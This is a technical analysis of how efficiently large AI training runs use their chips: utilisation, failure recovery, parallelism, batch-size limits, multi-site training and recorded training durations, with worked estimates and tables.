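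Uneven load also wastes time. In a sparse model, the router may send more tokens to some experts than to others, and the chips holding the busier experts finish late. When developers place successive layers on different chips, the chips holding the later layers are idle at the start of a step, and those holding the earlier layers are idle at the end.

Some of the chips' work also does not count as useful. Processing a token creates intermediate results that the chip uses again when it works out the corrections. Storing all of them can take more memory than the chip has, so developers often discard some or all of them and recalculate them later. Recalculating all of them raises the chip's work from six to eight FLOP per parameter per token, which caps MFU at 75% even if no circuit is ever idle.

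Goodput falls when hardware fails, software crashes or engineers stop the run on purpose. After each stop, the run reloads a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's state) and repeats any work done since that save. Vahdat writes that Google designed the TPU 8t to "target over 97% 'goodput'". This is a design goal, and Google had not yet put the chip on general sale when he published the figure.

### Why MFU can fall while a run gets faster

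A low MFU does not necessarily mean a slow run. Suppose a training step takes 10 seconds, with 4 seconds spent on arithmetic at the chip's peak rate and 6 on communication, memory traffic and waiting. MFU is 40%. If the developer switches to a chip or number format with twice the peak rate and the other 6 seconds don't change, the arithmetic takes 2 seconds and the whole step takes 8. MFU falls to 25%, but the run takes 20% less time.

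Real systems do somewhat better than this, because new chips also have faster memory and links, and shorter numbers mean less data to move. Published results still show the pattern. ByteDance reported an MFU of 55% for a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 A100-generation chips, or about 170 × 10¹² useful FLOP/s per chip. Meta's MFU for Llama 3.1 405B on H100s was only 41%, but each chip delivered about 400 × 10¹² useful FLOP/s. That is 2.3 times the useful speed, from a chip whose peak speed is 3.2 times the A100's. The comparison is rough because the models and companies differ.

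High MFU is even harder to reach on Rubin, whose 8-bit peak is nearly nine times the H100's but whose memory bandwidth, 19.2 × 10¹² bytes per second, is less than six times as high. To keep its 8-bit arithmetic units busy, Rubin must use each number it loads from memory about 910 times, compared with 590 for the H100. Gupta and Mugazambi describe how Google's engineers are addressing the same problem in the TPU 8t, which overlaps rescaling and format conversion with matrix multiplication so that the matrix unit spends less time idle.

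It would therefore be a mistake to apply a 40% MFU from 16-bit H100 runs to the 8-bit peak of a newer chip, or to assume that the gain between generations equals the ratio of their peaks. Patel and Nishball (2025), who ran tests on up to 2,048 H100s, warn in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that comparing H100 with GB200 is less simple than Nvidia suggests. Nvidia projects that Rubin can train sparse models with a quarter as many GPUs as GB200. That projection cannot be based on 16-bit arithmetic, because the 16-bit peak rose only 1.6-fold.

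### What measured runs achieved

Meta's 2024 paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* is still the fullest public account of a very large run. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s and reported a model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) of 38 to 43%, depending on the number of chips and the length of the texts. It also reported that more than 90% of the elapsed time was spent on useful training.

Meta's reported total of 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405-billion-parameter model provides a separate check on the whole run. That total equals 78 days if all 16,384 chips worked throughout. Dividing 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by those chip-hours gives 342 × 10¹² FLOP/s per chip, or 35% of the 16-bit peak. This is slightly below the 37% that 41% MFU and 90% goodput would give, so the reported losses account for nearly all of the gap between peak and useful work.

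DeepSeek-V3 allows the same sum for an 8-bit run. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours of pretraining on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The duration follows directly:

**2,664,000 chip-hours ÷ 2,048 chips = 1,301 hours, or 54 days**

DeepSeek trained the model, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Each chip averaged 343 × 10¹² FLOP/s, which is 35% of its 16-bit peak and 17% of its 8-bit peak.

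DeepSeek and Meta got almost exactly the same amount of useful arithmetic per chip-hour. DeepSeek needed about a twelfth of the chip-hours because its model needed about a twelfth of the computation. DeepSeek's use of 8-bit arithmetic probably did no more than offset the efficiency lost to a sparse model and slower links.

Meta reported 390 × 10¹² FLOP/s per GPU when training Llama 4 Behemoth in 8-bit precision on 32,000 GPUs. If the GPUs were H100s, which Meta used for the smaller Llama 4 models, that is 20% of the 8-bit peak and slightly less per chip than Meta achieved when training Llama 3 in 16-bit precision.

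| Run | Chips | Format | Useful FLOP/s per chip | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 175B model | 12,288 A100-generation | 16-bit | 172 × 10¹² | 55% | none |
| Llama 3.1 405B, while running | 16,384 H100 | 16-bit | 400 × 10¹² | 41% | not used |
| Llama 3.1 405B, all chip-hours | up to 16,384 H100 | 16-bit | 342 × 10¹² | 35% | not used |
| Llama 4 Behemoth, while running | 32,000, probably H100 | 8-bit | 390 × 10¹² | 39% | 20% |
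| DeepSeek-V3, all chip-hours | 2,048 H800 | 8-bit | 343 × 10¹² | 35% | 17% |

An MFU is therefore ambiguous unless its peak rate is given. For the same Behemoth run, one engineer could report an MFU of 39% and another 20%, depending on the peak rate each used.

The lowest figure for a major developer is xAI's. According to The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*, a person who saw an internal memo said the company's MFU had been around 11% in recent weeks, across some 500,000 Nvidia GPUs. A researcher at a rival called that appallingly low, but added that most of xAI's competitors struggle to exceed 40%.

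The 11% may not describe any one training run. According to The Information, utilisation is low partly because GPU use jumps during an experiment and drops while researchers study the results and decide what to try next. A fleet-wide average would include those lulls, which a long pretraining run largely avoids. The figure is a better guide to how much total work a company gets from its chips over a year than to the speed of its next flagship run.

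### Chip failures and recovery

All the chips in a conventional training run have to finish each step before the next can begin, so one failed chip can stop the whole run. If failures are independent and equally likely for each chip, the average time between interruptions shrinks in proportion to the number of chips:

**time between interruptions = chip-hours per interruption ÷ number of chips**

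Meta counted 466 interruptions in a 54-day window of the Llama 3 run. Engineers planned 47 of them, for instance to update software, and 419 were unexpected. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites one hardware failure every 2.78 hours from this run, but that figure counts all 466 interruptions, including the planned ones. Counting only the unexpected ones gives one every 3.1 hours, or one per 50,700 chip-hours, which is equivalent to almost six years of running a single H100.

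Other runs suggest that failures do rise roughly in proportion to the number of chips. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, reports one or two GPU failures a week when the open research project BigScience trained BLOOM on 384 GPUs. That is one per 32,000 to 65,000 chip-hours, a range that includes Meta's figure for a cluster 43 times as large. The two counts are not quite comparable, because Meta's includes network and software faults. The survey also mentions more than 100 failures over several weeks in ByteDance's run on 12,288 GPUs.

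At Meta's rate, 16,000 chips would have an unexpected interruption every 3.2 hours, and 500,000 chips would have one every six minutes. The effect on goodput depends on how long each recovery takes and how much work the run has to repeat. The table compares three cases. In the slow case, the developer saves the model every 10 minutes and needs 10 minutes to restart. In the other two, the developer saves the model after every step, so the run repeats almost no work. Restarting takes four minutes in one of these cases and one minute in the other.

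| Chips | Time between interruptions | Goodput, slow recovery | Goodput, 4-minute restart | Goodput, 1-minute restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 3.2 hours | 93% | 98% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 64% | 88% | 97% |
| 500,000 | 6 minutes | 15% | 60% | 86% |

A recovery process that works well enough for 16,000 chips would make a 500,000-chip cluster almost useless for a single training run, because the next failure would usually come before the next save. If restarting took one minute, the same cluster would lose only about a seventh of its time.

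ByteDance's engineers give the most detailed account of how to achieve this. Over three months they recorded incidents in 778,135 training jobs, most of them far smaller than a frontier run. Errors in CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on its GPUs, made up 36% of the incidents. Another 17% were engineers stopping a job to change code or data. Hardware was often not the cause. In one month of jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, the users' own code caused 41 of the 62 illegal memory accesses.

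An ordinary failure with an error message takes about a minute to detect and 2 to 15 minutes to locate. Failures without a message can waste hours. Sometimes a job hangs, and older systems detect this only when a timer runs out after 30 or 60 minutes. The worst failures come from chips that make wrong calculations without reporting an error. Wan and colleagues describe one such case that took more than eight hours of testing to trace, and found that Nvidia's diagnostic tool catches only 70% of these faults.

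The ByteRobust system saves time mainly by removing suspect machines without finding the exact cause of a fault. When a fault is hard to find, it removes the whole group of machines that probably contains it, for example eight machines when only one or two are faulty. Spare machines that have already passed their checks take over. Four spares are enough for a job on 1,024 machines in 99% of cases. When the code changes, the system keeps the running environment in place instead of sending the job back through the scheduler, which cuts the wait on 16,384 GPUs from 768 seconds to 65.

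Saving the model more often means repeating less work after a failure, but it used to slow training substantially. In ByteDance's test on 16,384 GPUs, a standard method paused training for 13 seconds at each save, and saving after every step reduced MFU to 43% of its normal value. ByteRobust kept MFU above 99% of normal by copying the data when the memory and network links would otherwise be idle. It also stores the backup copies on machines that are unlikely to fail together, so a restart need not fetch terabytes from remote storage.

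With these methods ByteDance reached a goodput of up to 97% over a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. If its chips failed as often as Meta's, each interruption delayed training by about ten minutes on average. The survey's worst example is a run that spent 56% of its time handling failures, so it took more than twice as long as it would have without them.

Ten minutes would still be far too long for 500,000 chips. Even a simple fault takes at least three minutes to detect and locate, which would use up a large part of the time at that scale. Developers will need more reliable hardware, or runs that carry on without the failed part. Wan and colleagues mention research systems that carry on by repeating some calculations on other machines or by rearranging the work among the remaining machines, but they consider these systems too limited in how they can divide a model. According to Vahdat, Google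 has built the TPU 8t's network to route around faulty links without interrupting the job.

Stops can also make a run faster overall if engineers use them to deploy better code. One ByteDance job on 1,000 GPUs started 28 times in 10 days because of faults and stops by engineers, and its MFU rose as the engineers improved the code. A forecaster who measures a run's speed in its first week may therefore underestimate its average speed.

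### Clusters with several generations of chip

Adding up the peak rates of all the chips on a site assumes that each can run at full speed, but in training the faster chips usually have to wait for the slower ones. The best-known case is Colossus 1, xAI's first large data centre, in Memphis. In 2026 Anthropic leased the whole site, with more than 220,000 GPUs, from SpaceX, which was by then xAI's parent company.

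The Tom's Hardware article *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used to train Grok* attributes the decision largely to the mixture of chips. It cites a report by the investment bank Mirae Asset Securities that lists about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. During training, the GB200s finish their share of each step early and wait for the other chips. Anthropic planned to use the site for inference, which means answering users' requests with trained models. Requests do not depend on one another, so the fast chips do not have to wait for the slow ones.

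The difference in chip speeds is too small to explain the 11% utilisation, which Tom's Hardware links to this mixture. H100s and H200s have the same peak rate. If every GB200 ran only as fast as an H100, the cluster would still have 88% of its combined 16-bit peak, and an overall utilisation of 40% would fall to about 35%. The 11% also came from a memo about some 500,000 GPUs, more than twice as many as Colossus 1 contains. Mixing chips causes other problems, such as having to tune software separately for each generation, but something else was probably wrong as well.

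Bloomberg's reporting suggests that the network was the problem. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026) reports that SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced models across three sites at once. The other two sites were more than 10 miles from Colossus 1, and ageing network equipment added to the delays between sites. Colossus 1 was Grok's original training cluster, so the Tom's Hardware headline overstates the problem if it suggests that no Grok model could train there.

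The larger Colossus 2 site uses only Blackwell chips, in two versions. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* counted 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s there in September 2026. Both have the same peak speed at 8 and 16 bits and differ only at 4 bits, so in most kinds of training they would spend little time waiting for each other.

Developers will keep having to choose between mixing chip generations in a training run and leaving some chips out. Epoch AI found that recent chip designs stay in use for frontier training for a median of 3.9 years after release, based on only five designs. A company that buys each new generation will therefore usually own two or three at once. Its total capacity, whether counted in chips or H100-equivalents, is then more than it can use at full efficiency in any one run.

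### A range for forecasts

For large 16-bit runs on H100s, a sensible range for overall utilisation is 30 to 45%. The lower end combines an MFU of 35% with a goodput of 90%, and the upper end an MFU of 45% with ByteDance's 97%. Llama 3.1's 35% is within this range, so the round figure of 40% is slightly optimistic. Runs in 8-bit arithmetic need a separate range because the peak is different. DeepSeek-V3 achieved 17% of its 8-bit peak and Behemoth 20% before any allowance for lost time, so 15 to 30% is reasonable. The upper end assumes that developers have since improved their 8-bit software, which no published frontier run confirms.

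Training Grok 4 on the example cluster would take 129 days at 45% utilisation, 145 at 40% and 193 at 30%. At xAI's reported 11%, it would take 526 days, which no developer would accept for a single run.

Assuming GPT-6 Astra's 100,000 Blackwell GPUs ran at 40% of their 16-bit peak, the training run had to last 58 days to match Grok 4's training compute. If OpenAI trained in 8 bits, the run had to last between 39 and 77 days. The 40,000 Rubin GPUs at Nvidia's 100-megawatt site would need 28 to 55 days to do the same computation in 8-bit arithmetic. Dividing that computation by the site's headline figure of two zettaflops gives three days.

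## Why ten times the chips do not cut training time to a tenth

Dividing a model's training compute by a cluster's speed assumes that any number of chips can share the work. In fact they can share only the work within a single training step. Each step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced, so the second step cannot begin until the first has finished, however many chips are free. This puts a floor under the duration:

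**shortest duration = number of steps × shortest possible time per step**

The number of steps is the number of training tokens divided by the number of tokens per batch. A run on 30 trillion tokens with 60 million tokens per batch takes 500,000 steps. At 10 seconds per step, the run takes 5 million seconds, or 58 days. These figures are realistic. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* gives more than 30 trillion training tokens for Llama 4 Behemoth and a maximum of 63 million tokens per batch for DeepSeek-V3.

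A developer with ten times as many chips can try to finish each step in one second instead of ten, or put ten times as much text into each step and take a tenth as many steps. Either would cut the run from about 60 days to about six if it worked perfectly.

More chips can shorten each training step, but the chips still need time to exchange results. Suppose a 60-day run has 10-second steps, and 1 second of each step goes on exchanges that more chips do not speed up. With ten times the chips, each step takes 1.9 seconds and the run takes about 11 days. Even with unlimited chips, the run would take six days. The extra chips could instead process larger batches, but there is a statistical limit to this, called the critical batch size.

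### Four ways to divide a step

*Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates how much data chips must exchange under each way of dividing a training run among them.

In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. Before updating the parameters, the groups have to add up their gradients, the corrections each group has calculated for every parameter. Each group receives about two numbers per parameter in every step, or about 400 gigabytes for a dense model with 100 billion parameters and 16-bit numbers. Adding groups does not reduce this amount, but it leaves each group with less arithmetic to do while the data is moving.

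Tensor parallelism splits the large matrices inside each layer across chips. Each chip can compute only part of the layer's output, so the chips have to combine their results in every layer, in both the forward and backward passes. This takes more traffic than the other methods, so developers usually keep the chips that share a layer inside one server or rack, where the links are fastest. At large scale, splitting each matrix by both rows and columns helps, because total traffic then grows only with the square root of the number of chips sharing the matrix.

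Pipeline parallelism divides a model's layers into successive stages on different chips. Each stage passes only the intermediate results for each token to the next, so little data moves between chips. However, chips sit idle at the start and end of each training step. Developers reduce this idle time by cutting the batch into slices and feeding them through one after another. With p stages and m slices, the idle share is (p − 1) / (p − 1 + m). With 16 stages, chips are idle 48% of the time if there are 16 slices and 19% if there are 64. A newer schedule removes the idle time by postponing part of the backward calculation, but it needs about twice as many slices as stages. Using more slices makes each one smaller, which is inefficient because the chips often have to reload the same parameters for each slice.

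Expert parallelism puts the experts of a sparse model on different chips. Each token's intermediate results travel to the chip that holds the chosen expert, and usually on to another chip at the next layer. The traffic is light if each token uses one expert, but grows when the router picks several, because the chips must then combine the experts' outputs.

Large runs combine these methods. For a fixed model and batch, adding chips leaves the total arithmetic unchanged but increases the total network traffic. Once network bandwidth limits the speed, utilisation typically falls with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, according to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph. Ten times the chips then makes the run 4.6 to 5.6 times as fast, so a 100-day run takes 18 to 22 days instead of 10. If latency, the delay before any data arrives, becomes the limit, extra chips save no time.

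### The critical batch size

The alternative is to give each chip as much work as before and put ten times as many tokens in the batch. Larger batches help because the gradient is an estimate from a sample of text, and more text makes the estimate more precise. At some point it is precise enough, and further text adds almost nothing. McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI expressed this in a formula in 2018:

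**progress per step = largest possible progress ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)**

The table shows what the formula implies for a whole run if the critical size stays constant.

| Batch size, relative to the critical size | Steps, relative to the minimum | Tokens, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

With ten times the chips, a developer whose batch is a tenth of the critical size can train 5.5 times as fast. A developer already at the critical size would train only 1.8 times as fast and would need 5.5 times as many tokens as before.

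In the 2018 experiments, the critical batch size rose as the model's loss fell. Developers therefore often start with small batches and enlarge them during the run. The experiments also found that, at equal loss, the critical batch size did not depend on the model's size.

Later measurements relate the critical size to the amount of training data, D. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula that Zhang and others fitted in 2024:

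**critical batch size ≈ 22.91 × D^0.47**

This gives a batch of 49 million tokens for a dataset of 30 trillion. Bergsma and others proposed in 2025 that the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of D, and Epoch AI extrapolates from their results to a batch of 1.1 billion tokens for a dataset of 2,000 trillion. Scaling that back to a dataset of 30 trillion gives a batch of about 135 million tokens.

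The two fits therefore differ by a factor of about three, and both are unreliable at this scale. The 2025 paper that uses Zhang's formula applied it to datasets of at most 152 billion tokens. But both fits show the same trend. If the batch can grow only with the square root of the data, the number of steps must also grow with the square root. A model with ten times the compute and, by the square-root rule, 3.2 times the data needs about 1.8 times as many sequential steps. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* supports the emphasis on data, because in its fitted formula the number of steps needed to reach a given loss at a given batch size depends mostly on the amount of data and hardly on the number of parameters.

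The critical batch size also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compared a newer optimiser, Muon, with the standard AdamW on a sparse model with 72 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. Muon reached a lower loss with twice the batch size, and so about half the steps. However, the Muon run began with small batches and enlarged them, while the AdamW baseline did not, so the optimiser may not explain the whole difference.

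*The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) compares five optimisers, each tuned separately at every batch size. SOAP did best from 128,000 to 1 million tokens per batch, but at 2 million Shampoo came first and SOAP third. Frontier batches are about 30 times larger than that, so these tests don't show which optimiser would need the fewest steps at that size.

### Where extra chips stop helping

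Erdil and Schneider-Joseph combine the communication costs and the critical batch size in one model. For a given amount of training compute, their program estimates a likely shape and batch size for the AI model, tries the possible ways of dividing the run among chips, and finds the smallest cluster that can finish in three months. They say efficient scaling ends when utilisation falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain.

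For H100s in servers of eight, that happens at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for dense models and 7 × 10²⁸ for sparse ones. The dense figure is about 40 times Grok 4's estimated training compute. The older A100 does slightly better, at 3 × 10²⁸ for dense models, because its network is faster relative to its arithmetic.

A developer willing to accept lower utilisation can train with more compute in the same time, until latency makes a larger run impossible. A matrix multiplication on an A100 took at least 4.5 microseconds in the researchers' tests, and they allow 9 microseconds to include communication. A model with 100 blocks and two multiplications per block needs 400 multiplications in sequence for a forward and a backward pass, so each training step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. About 2.2 billion such steps fit into three months. At 4 million tokens per step, the run could process 8.8 × 10¹⁵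 tokens, enough to train a model with 440 trillion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that run would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Both limits rise with the square of the duration. Doubling the length of a latency-limited run doubles the number of steps and therefore the number of tokens. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the model can then also be twice as large, which makes four times the compute. For the utilisation limit, the number of chips that a run can keep busy is proportional to the model's size, which grows with the square root of training compute. With C for training compute and T for duration:

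**C ∝ chips × T ∝ √C × T, so C ∝ T²**

| Duration | Utilisation starts to fall (dense, H100) | Latency limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| 3 months | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 2 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| 6 months | 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 8 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| 12 months | 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 3 × 10³² FLOP |

By the same relation, a dense run with Grok 4's training compute could take as little as two weeks on H100s before utilisation fell. Finishing in two weeks at 40% utilisation would require about a million H100s. The example cluster of 100,000 H100s needs 145 days, so ten times the chips could in principle cut the time to about a tenth, but a second tenfold increase could not do so again. Even the first increase would be hard in practice because chip failures, which the model leaves out, would interrupt a run on a million chips every three minutes at Meta's rate.

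### How firm the limits are

Several other assumptions make the limits look too high. The analysis assumes that tokens are spread evenly over the experts and that most communication overlaps with arithmetic. It also assumes 20 training tokens per parameter, while developers now use many more. A model trained on 150 tokens per parameter needs more steps for the same compute, so with the same batch size its latency limit would be 7.5 times lower, at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

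The assumption about batch size matters more and probably makes the limits too low. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's baseline assumption is that the critical batch size grows with only the sixth root of training compute. When they instead used a 2024 estimate from DeepSeek, which is close to the cube root, efficient scaling continued to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Bergsma's scaling with the square root of the data corresponds to the fourth root of compute, which is between the two. In the simplest version of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, using the fourth root would raise the three-month limit from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3's batches of 63 million tokens were already more than twice the size that the baseline assumption gives for a model of its compute and sparsity.

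A wider model with fewer layers has fewer multiplications in sequence, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how much performance it would lose.

Faster hardware helps most when bandwidth and latency improve together. For dense models, cutting every delay tenfold alone raises the limit from 2 × 10²⁸ to 10²⁹ FLOP, and linking all the chips at the speed used inside one server alone raises it to 4 × 10²⁹. Doing both raises it to 5 × 10³¹.

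Newer clusters have improved bandwidth mainly inside the rack. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* describes racks that connect 72 Blackwell GPUs over the fastest links, compared with 8 H100s in the model's servers, so tensor parallelism can span more GPUs. Between racks, each GPU has 800 gigabits per second of bandwidth, twice the H100's figure in the model, but its 16-bit arithmetic is 2.5 times as fast. Bandwidth between racks has therefore grown slightly less than arithmetic speed.

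Cost may limit the size of training runs well before latency does. At 2024 rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars.

### Training across several sites

A developer that cannot get enough power in one place can connect several sites. Tensor and expert parallelism require chips to exchange data too often for long distances, so NVIDIA recommends data or pipeline parallelism between sites. With data parallelism, each site processes part of the batch, and the sites exchange gradients once per step. The link must carry roughly one number per parameter in each direction, fast enough that the chips do not wait long.

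Epoch AI worked through an extreme case, a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites next to gas power plants in the eastern United States. The run would train a sparse model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, on 2,000 trillion tokens. It would use 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times Grok 4's total, and last about 100 days. With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, it would have 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each.

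In every training step, each link between neighbouring sites carries the gradients for 72 trillion parameters, about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is 1,000 terabits). At 6 petabits per second this takes 190 milliseconds, and the signal takes another 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The exchange would add less than 5% to the training time. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, under 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

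This calculation assumes that coordination inside each site is solved, and it uses the high estimate of the critical batch size. Zhang's formula gives about 360 million tokens per batch for the same dataset. With batches of that size, each step would have to take 1.6 seconds, and the same exchange would add about 14%.

Developers have already trained models across sites at smaller scales. NVIDIA reports training a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs, half in Chicago and half about 1,000 kilometres away in Ashburn, Virginia. The run kept over 96% of its single-site speed, and model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) fell from 51% to 49%. The software limited long-distance traffic by adding up gradients within each site before exchanging them, and it overlapped the exchange with other work. These results are NVIDIA's account of its own software, on a small cluster. With 30 times the chips and the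 same batch size, each step would be far shorter, so the link would have to be much faster to keep up.

The web page *multicluster training* collects statements from other developers. Google trained its first Gemini models across several sites, with one copy of the model on each group of 4,096 chips and data parallelism between the groups. OpenAI confirmed that it used several clusters for GPT-4.5. Neither statement includes a figure for how much speed was lost. SpaceX had difficulty linking three sites around Memphis, which shows that old network equipment can cause trouble even over short distances.

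Microsoft has announced a larger system, a dedicated optical network called the AI WAN that connects its Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin. In *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, Nadella, the chief executive, told Dwarkesh Patel that the goal is to combine the sites' computing power for a large training job. Neither he nor Microsoft's announcement described a completed run across the two regions. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) likewise says that the linked gigawatt-scale sites of Microsoft and Google "could be used" in this way.

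Microsoft says the AI WAN can carry up to 400 terabits per second. If all of that capacity were available between two sites, they could exchange the gradients of a trillion-parameter model in 0.04 seconds. The 72-trillion-parameter model in Epoch AI's example would need 2.9 seconds, or 60% of the time for a step. The announced network is therefore fast enough for models of about Kimi K2's size, but not for a 10-gigawatt run like Epoch AI's unless most of the exchange overlaps with arithmetic.

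Sites can also exchange data less often. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides the chips into groups, each of which trains its own copy of the model. At every step, a group exchanges only one of 24 fragments of the parameters with a central program, which merges what has arrived without waiting for slow or broken groups. The method needs about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

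Google researchers trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens while simulating failures in a cluster of 1.2 million chips. Their method kept 88% of the simulated cluster's time productive, compared with 58% for conventional data parallelism, and models trained by the two methods scored almost the same on text tests. The method also matched conventional training at 9 billion parameters. The experiments used on the order of a thousand real chips, so the method is unproven at frontier scale.

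Douillard and colleagues also simulated what happens when extra chips become available for part of a run. With conventional training, 25% more chips made the run 7% longer, because the new chips had to receive a copy of the model and exchanges with distant chips took more time. With temporary access to four times the chips, conventional training finished 20% sooner and their own method 38% sooner. Even a perfect system could have saved only about 38%, because the extra chips were available for only half of the computation.

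### Reinforcement learning and long tasks

In RL, the model makes many independent attempts at tasks before each parameter update. Chips in different places can generate these attempts without exchanging gradients. They only need the new parameters from time to time, and they send back the finished attempts. Epoch AI expects generating RL attempts and synthetic data to be much of a 10-gigawatt cluster's work in practice, and considers both easier to spread across sites than pretraining.

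The model still has to generate each attempt one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Suppose a task takes 100,000 tokens and the chips generate 50 tokens per second for each attempt. One attempt then lasts 2,000 seconds, or 33 minutes. If the developer waits for all the attempts to finish before adjusting the parameters, 1,000 steps take at least 23 days. Ten times the chips would allow ten times as many attempts per step but would not shorten the steps. With tasks of a million tokens, the same 1,000 steps would take 231 days, plus any time spent waiting for programs or tests to finish.

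Steps this long need little bandwidth between sites. Sending a trillion 16-bit parameters to another site every 33 minutes takes 8 gigabits per second, which an ordinary business internet connection can supply.

Asynchronous RL reduces the waiting. Some chips keep generating attempts while others adjust the parameters, using each attempt soon after it finishes. If the developer accepts attempts that began up to eight versions of the model ago, the parameters can change every 250 seconds in the 100,000-token example, and 1,000 steps take three days instead of 23. But the model then learns from the behaviour of an older version, which may not show what the current one should change. Developers therefore have to limit how old an attempt can be, and this limit slows training more when tasks are longer. With million-token tasks and the same limit of eight versions, 1,000 steps would take at least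 29 days, however many chips the developer used.

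## How long training runs last and what limits their length

Some training steps must happen one after another, which sets a minimum length for a run, but developers rarely have enough chips to get near it. The largest runs on record each lasted about three months. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) argued in *The longest training run* that a run should last no more than about 14 months, because a longer one would be outperformed by a run that started later with better hardware and algorithms.

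### The published record

The durations below come from Epoch AI's table of training times. They cover all six models in the table trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, plus three earlier language models for comparison.

| Model | Published | Training compute | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 15 |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | December 2021 | 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 38 |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 64 |
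| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 95 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 100 |
| Mistral Large (Mistral AI) | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 104 |
| Nemotron-4 340B (Nvidia) | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 92 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 89 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 90 |

The six largest training runs all took between 89 and 104 days, although their compute differed by a factor of 32. Developers used faster clusters for the larger runs. The best-supported assumption for a frontier run of unknown length is therefore 90 to 100 days. The true durations may vary more than these figures suggest, since some are outside estimates and "about three months" is a natural round figure.

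Developers with modest clusters have sometimes trained for longer. BLOOM took 117 days, LG's EXAONE 4.0 took 133 and Falcon-180B took 180. Each used less than a fifth of GPT-4's training compute. The longest run in the table lasted 296 days and produced OpenAI Five, a 2019 system that plays the computer game Dota 2.

Data on training durations is becoming scarcer. Epoch AI's table has about 30 models from 2022 and nearly as many from 2023, but only 10 from 2024 and three from the first seven months of 2025. Of those three, only Grok 3 is a frontier language model. OpenAI has not disclosed how long GPT-6 Astra's training run lasted.

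Developers of open models publish more, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full calendar for a 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished model. The main pretraining stage, on 5.5 trillion tokens, took 9.5 days on 512 H100s and another 35 on 1,024. Two short stages with specially selected data and long documents added about 2.5 days, and post-training took about nine. At the reported speed of 1,960 tokens per second per GPU, the main stage should have taken about 780,000 GPU-hours, but it took 977,000, so crashes and slow periods used up a fifth of the GPU-hours.

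Other recently disclosed runs were smaller. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* reports 33 days of pretraining for a sparse model with 13 billion active parameters. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports 23 days of pretraining on a much smaller cluster. By an outside estimate, Microsoft AI needed about 21 days to pretrain the base of its MAI-Thinking-1 model on 8,192 Nvidia B200s.

| Model | Chips | Pretraining compute | Days of pretraining |
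|---|---|---|---|
| EngGPT2 | up to 512 A100s | 5.5 × 10²² FLOP | 23 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 512, then 1,024 H100s | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 47 |
| Trinity Large | 2,048 B300s | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 33 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800s | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 54 |
| Apertus 70B | 4,096 GH200s | 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | about 90 |

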